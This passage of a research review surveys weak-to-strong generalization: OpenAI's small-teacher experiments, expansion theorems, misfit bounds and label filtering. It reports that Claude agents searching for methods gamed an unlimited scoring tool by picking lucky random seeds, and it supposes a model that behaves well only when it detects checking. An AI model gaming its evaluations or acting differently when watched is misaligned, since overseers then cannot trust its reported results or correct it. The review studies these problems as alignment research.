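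They estimate the groups in two steps because real examples aren't labeled as easy or hard. First, they classify examples on which the teacher has low confidence as hard-only. Then they classify a remaining example as overlap if its internal representation closely resembles that of some hard-only example. An algorithm that looks for abrupt shifts in the sorted scores sets both cutoffs.

They tested the idea on 19 language datasets, with a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student, and on nine datasets for programmatic weak supervision. Within each dataset, they kept the number of training examples fixed and varied the share of detected overlap examples from 0 to 100%. Accuracy generally rose with that share. At low shares the student could be worse than its teacher, and at high shares it sometimes approached a student trained on true labels. The estimated share of overlap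 examples in the datasets themselves ranged from 13% in PAWS, a dataset of reworded sentence pairs, to 77% in a dataset of Amazon reviews. These estimates can be very noisy. For IMDb, the average count over 20 repetitions was 4,485 out of 10,000, with a standard deviation of 2,621.

These tests have a confound. Overlap examples often replace hard-only ones, which the teacher labels badly. Hard-only examples make up 86% of the non-overlap examples in HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. A higher overlap share therefore also means cleaner labels, which could raise accuracy without any transfer from easy patterns to hard ones.

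Experiments on artificial data, where the patterns are known, help separate the two explanations. Adding overlap examples improved accuracy mainly on hard-only test examples, as the theory predicts. Adding easy-only examples, which also have clean labels, did not produce this improvement. This supports the proposed mechanism, although the easy and hard patterns were built into the data.

Shin and colleagues also used overlap density to choose between data sources. Their algorithm repeatedly samples from the source with the highest estimated density plus a bonus for sources it has tried less often. They split each language dataset into one source with 90% overlap and another with 10%, and ran the algorithm for 25 rounds. On some datasets, including the Amazon reviews, but not all, the resulting students beat those trained on randomly chosen sources. They used the same detection method to create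 the two sources and to choose between them, so the test was easier than choosing between sources found in practice.

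## What the theory says about OpenAI's experiments

Developers train chatbots such as ChatGPT partly on people's ratings of their answers, which makes highly rated answers more likely. This works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. If a future model writes a million lines of complicated code, reviewers may be unable to tell whether the code is safe, or even whether it does what the user asked.

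OpenAI researchers had no superhuman model to experiment on in 2023, so they tested an analogy. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one in place of the superhuman model.

### Training GPT-4 on a small model's labels

For each task, they trained three models:

1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels for half of the training data. This teacher then labeled the other half.
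2. They fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. They fine-tuned the same larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the "ceiling", an estimate of what the student could do with perfect supervision.

They summarized each experiment by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

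If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 50%. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

On 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or answering commonsense questions, PGR was above 20% even for the widest gaps between teacher and student, and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, PGR could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but it was near zero for the smallest teachers, and for any given teacher it fell as the student grew. Results were worst on reward modeling, where the task was to predict which of several chatbot answers a person would prefer. PGR there was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. Of the three settings, reward modeling is the closest to how developers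 supervise chatbots in practice.

Burns and colleagues improved on this for some tasks. Their *confidence loss* adds a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they differ from the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

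The students must have copied some of their teachers' mistakes, because on all three tasks ordinary students' rate of agreement with the teacher was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, and the confidence loss reduced the copying further. Longer training increased it. When the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 points on language tasks and 5 on reward modeling, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

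Burns and colleagues name two ways in which their setup may be easier than supervising a superhuman model. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may imitate human errors more easily than these students imitated a small model's errors. The students had also seen human-level work on similar tasks in their pretraining data, whereas no text contains examples of superhuman work. They began to address the second problem by testing a vision model pretrained without labels, which still clearly outperformed its teacher, the much older image classifier AlexNet.

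### Checking the theorem's conditions

An OpenAI "Superalignment Fast" grant paid for part of Lang and colleagues' work. They call their theory a step toward understanding OpenAI's results, but they don't check whether OpenAI's setup meets their conditions, so readers can only infer from the conditions how well the theorems apply to it.

The teachers labeled every example in the second half of the data, so the uncovered set is empty and only the theorem on pseudolabel correction applies. Coverage expansion would matter if researchers dropped the labels the teacher was unsure of, or if human supervisors could judge only the easy cases. The second case may be closer to the real problem, because reviewers who can check short programs but not long ones leave the long ones unlabeled. But the theorem on uncovered examples counts only direct neighbors, and a million-line program has no close variant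 short enough to check.

The theory assumes that every input has one correct label. This suits most of the language tasks but not reward modeling, because people often disagree about which answer is better. The theorems also assume that the weak teacher mislabels no more than half of any class. A small model may exceed that limit, and on hard chess puzzles it may be wrong most of the time.

In language tasks, paraphrases are natural neighbors. In chess, moving a single pawn can change the best move, so few positions have close variants with the same answer, and the expansion parameter c may be very small. That would fit the poor results with small teachers, but it is only a guess because Burns and colleagues measured neither expansion nor robustness.

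The agreement figures from OpenAI's experiments limit how large c could have been if the students were fully robust. With q = 0, a fully robust student has a weak error of at least cα, so c is at most the weak error divided by α. Students that agree with the teacher more often than the teacher is right have a weak error below α. For example, if the teacher is wrong on 30% of examples and a fully robust student disagrees with it on 20%, c is at most 0.67 in at least one class. So either expansion fell short of the ideal value of 1 or the students were not fully robust.

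Human supervisors pose a harder problem when their errors are systematic. Suppose that reviewers always miss a certain kind of security flaw, however the programmer rewrites the code. None of these mistakes has a correctly labeled neighbor, so if all the reviewers' mistakes are like this, c is zero and a robust student can copy them all. If half are, c is at most 0.5 for any robust student that gets all the correctly labeled examples right. Such a student might correct the other mistakes and keep the systematic ones. Its PGR could then be fairly high even though its remaining errors were exactly those the reviewers cannot see.

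No one could measure c directly on a superhuman task, because that requires knowing which of the teacher's labels are wrong. Researchers could measure c on tasks that people can check and hope that it is similar on superhuman tasks, but people may well make different kinds of errors on tasks that are too hard for them.

The theory also doesn't model a student that misbehaves on purpose. The bounds hold regardless of why the student answers as it does, but only over one fixed population of examples. A model that could detect when people were checking its work might meet all the theory's conditions on the checked examples and behave differently elsewhere.

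### Will a strong enough student learn to imitate?

A perfect copy of the teacher minimizes the weak error, so a student powerful enough to represent its teacher should learn to copy it, given enough labels. On this view, weak-to-strong generalization is a by-product of incomplete training and will disappear as students get stronger and have more data. Burns and colleagues accept part of this objection, since they expect ordinary training on weak labels to produce perfect imitation and a PGR of zero with infinite data.

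Lang and colleagues' theorems already concern the whole population of examples, so infinite data alone does not undermine them. If c is above zero, a fully robust student still cannot copy its teacher perfectly. But training that only minimizes disagreement with the weak teacher's labels favors a student that gives up robustness, and the theorems do not explain why a student would keep it.

OpenAI's experiments support both sides. Larger students copied fewer errors, whereas one would expect them to copy more if capacity were the only obstacle to imitation. This may be because a small network's mistakes are intricate, so a larger network needs more data to reproduce them than to learn the task itself. Longer training led to more copying, as the objection predicts. In a separate test with artificial errors, Burns and colleagues found that students did better when the teacher's errors were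 harder to imitate. That offers little reassurance about human errors, because a future model may have learned to predict them before fine-tuning.

### Two explanations without expansion

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, start from the student's failure to fit the teacher's labels, which they call *misfit*. Their result concerns the prediction of numbers, with errors measured by squared distance. They assume that the functions the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that the average of any two is also in the set, and that the correct function belongs to it. The trained student is the function in the set that lies closest to the teacher. By a version of Pythagoras's theorem,

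student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

If the teacher's mean squared error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15.

Here more disagreement with the teacher guarantees a larger gain, whereas in Lang and colleagues' bounds a higher weak error makes the guarantee worse. The two results differ because the first assumes that the student is the best fit in a set that contains the truth, so its disagreement with the teacher reflects the teacher's errors. Lang and colleagues allow any sufficiently robust student, including one that disagrees because it makes its own mistakes.

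Neural networks generally don't form a convex set. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to classification and relaxed the convexity assumption by letting the student be a mixture of k strong models. This adds an error term that vanishes as k grows. But if the set contains both the teacher and the truth, the best fit to the teacher is the teacher itself, so the misfit and the guaranteed gain are both zero, as expected from the imitation objection.

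*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) proves that a student can improve on a teacher it could have imitated perfectly. The proof relies on strong assumptions about the data instead of expansion. Each input is a list of normally distributed features, with far more features than training examples. A small group of features varies much more than the rest, and the correct label is the sign of one feature in that group. The group stands out more in the student's version of the data than in the teacher's.

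The teacher learns from so few correct labels that it barely beats a coin flip. The student then trains on a larger number of the teacher's labels and fits all of them exactly, including the wrong ones, with the smallest weights that will do so. Its accuracy on new examples is

1/2 + arctan(λ)/π,

where λ is the ratio of signal to noise in its output. A ratio of 1 gives 75% accuracy and a ratio of 10 gives about 97%. As the problem grows, λ goes to infinity if there are enough weak labels and to zero if there are too few, so the student ends up either nearly perfect or guessing. In the successful case, the teacher's errors are spread thinly over a huge number of minor features, while its faint signal is concentrated on one that the student weights heavily.

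Wu and Sahai expect that even in their model, the student will imitate the teacher's errors again once the weak labels far outnumber the features. Expansion bounds are of little use for a teacher this weak, because with α = 0.49 and c = 1, each percentage point of weak error above α adds 50 points to the bound.

### What pretraining contributes

If students resist their teachers' errors because of what they learned in pretraining, the effect should be absent early in pretraining and appear later. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) tested this on 154 saved checkpoints of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. The researchers froze each checkpoint and trained a linear classifier on it to predict preferences between chatbot answers, using labels from a teacher model with about a billion parameters. Students built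 on the earliest checkpoints, such as the first 15 of Pythia, did not beat their teachers. Later ones did, and the gains then leveled off.

The student's accuracy closely tracked how well a linear classifier could predict the correct answer from the frozen model's features (R² was about 0.90 for Pythia on a harmlessness dataset). This fits Lang and colleagues' account. As pretraining brings texts with similar meanings closer together, it should become harder for a linear classifier to single out the teacher's mistakes. But better features would also help a student trained on correct labels, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the student resists the teacher's errors. Yao and colleagues also did not measure expansion.

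They also trained students for much longer on artificial data. Students with a good starting point quickly became better than their teacher, then slowly drifted back toward its level of error. Pretraining may therefore only delay the student's imitation of its teacher, not prevent it.

### Selecting labels and automating the search

Another way to limit imitation is to remove the teacher's mistakes before training the student. In *Trust Functions* (June 2026), Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether each of the teacher's answers was correct. The student then learned only from the answers the network rated most likely to be correct. In Lang and colleagues' terms, filtering lowers α, the error rate of the teacher's labels, but leaves some examples without labels, so the student also depends on coverage expansion.

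On science and commonsense questions, a 13-billion-parameter student scored 73.8% before any fine-tuning. It scored 80.9% after fine-tuning on filtered labels from a teacher that scored 43.1%, 74.7% with randomly chosen labels from that teacher, and 81.2% with correct labels. PGR measures progress from the teacher's accuracy, so the student had already closed 81% of the gap before fine-tuning. A high PGR can therefore reflect ability the student had before fine-tuning, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure progress from the student's initial accuracy instead.

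OpenAI's chess results fall outside the theory. The weakest teacher solved only 6.9% of the puzzles, yet a 14-billion-parameter student trained on a random selection of its answers solved 38.1%. Perhaps the wrong answers were spread over so many different moves that the right ones still stood out, which cannot happen with two classes. Filtering the answers raised the student's score to 44.1%, above the 39.9% it reached with correct labels. The filter tended to keep easier puzzles, and 95% of the answers it kept were correct.

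The filter has to be trained on correct labels. For the science and commonsense questions, these labels came from a different set of multiple-choice questions, and for chess, from other puzzles in the same collection. The filter became less reliable when the type of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. For superhuman tasks, one would need to get the correct labels from a similar task that people can still check.

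*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes how Anthropic had AI agents search for better methods. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters taught a Qwen model with four billion to predict preferences between chatbot answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude agents working in parallel reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some exploited this, for example by picking lucky random seeds, so the 0.97 may be somewhat inflated.

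The agents' best method also worked on checking mathematical answers and computer code. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on code. It relied on the student's guesses before training, which were much worse on code. The researchers then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which is too small to distinguish from random variation. They suspect they failed to get a strong enough signal from the base model. The method they tried on Sonnet 4 estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each example. This is closer to the noise models Lang and colleagues reject than to the approach Lang and colleagues propose.

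Lang and colleagues don't offer a training method, but they suggest choosing neighborhoods and a type of student that expand well, then fitting the weak labels while keeping the student as robust as possible. Two of the agents' methods resemble parts of this recipe. One, with a PGR of 0.93, rewards the student for preferring the same answer when the order of the two answers is swapped. This is robustness where each pair's only neighbor is the same pair in reverse order. By the theorem's logic, the method can correct the teacher only where the teacher's verdict depends on the order.

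The other, with a PGR of 0.75, favors examples whose weak label matches those of their nearest neighbors in the student's embedding space. (The agents called it "Overlap Density", but it does not detect the easy and hard patterns that Shin and his coauthors had in mind.) It tends to discard an isolated mistake among correct labels, but it can keep a cluster of examples that the teacher mislabels in the same way.
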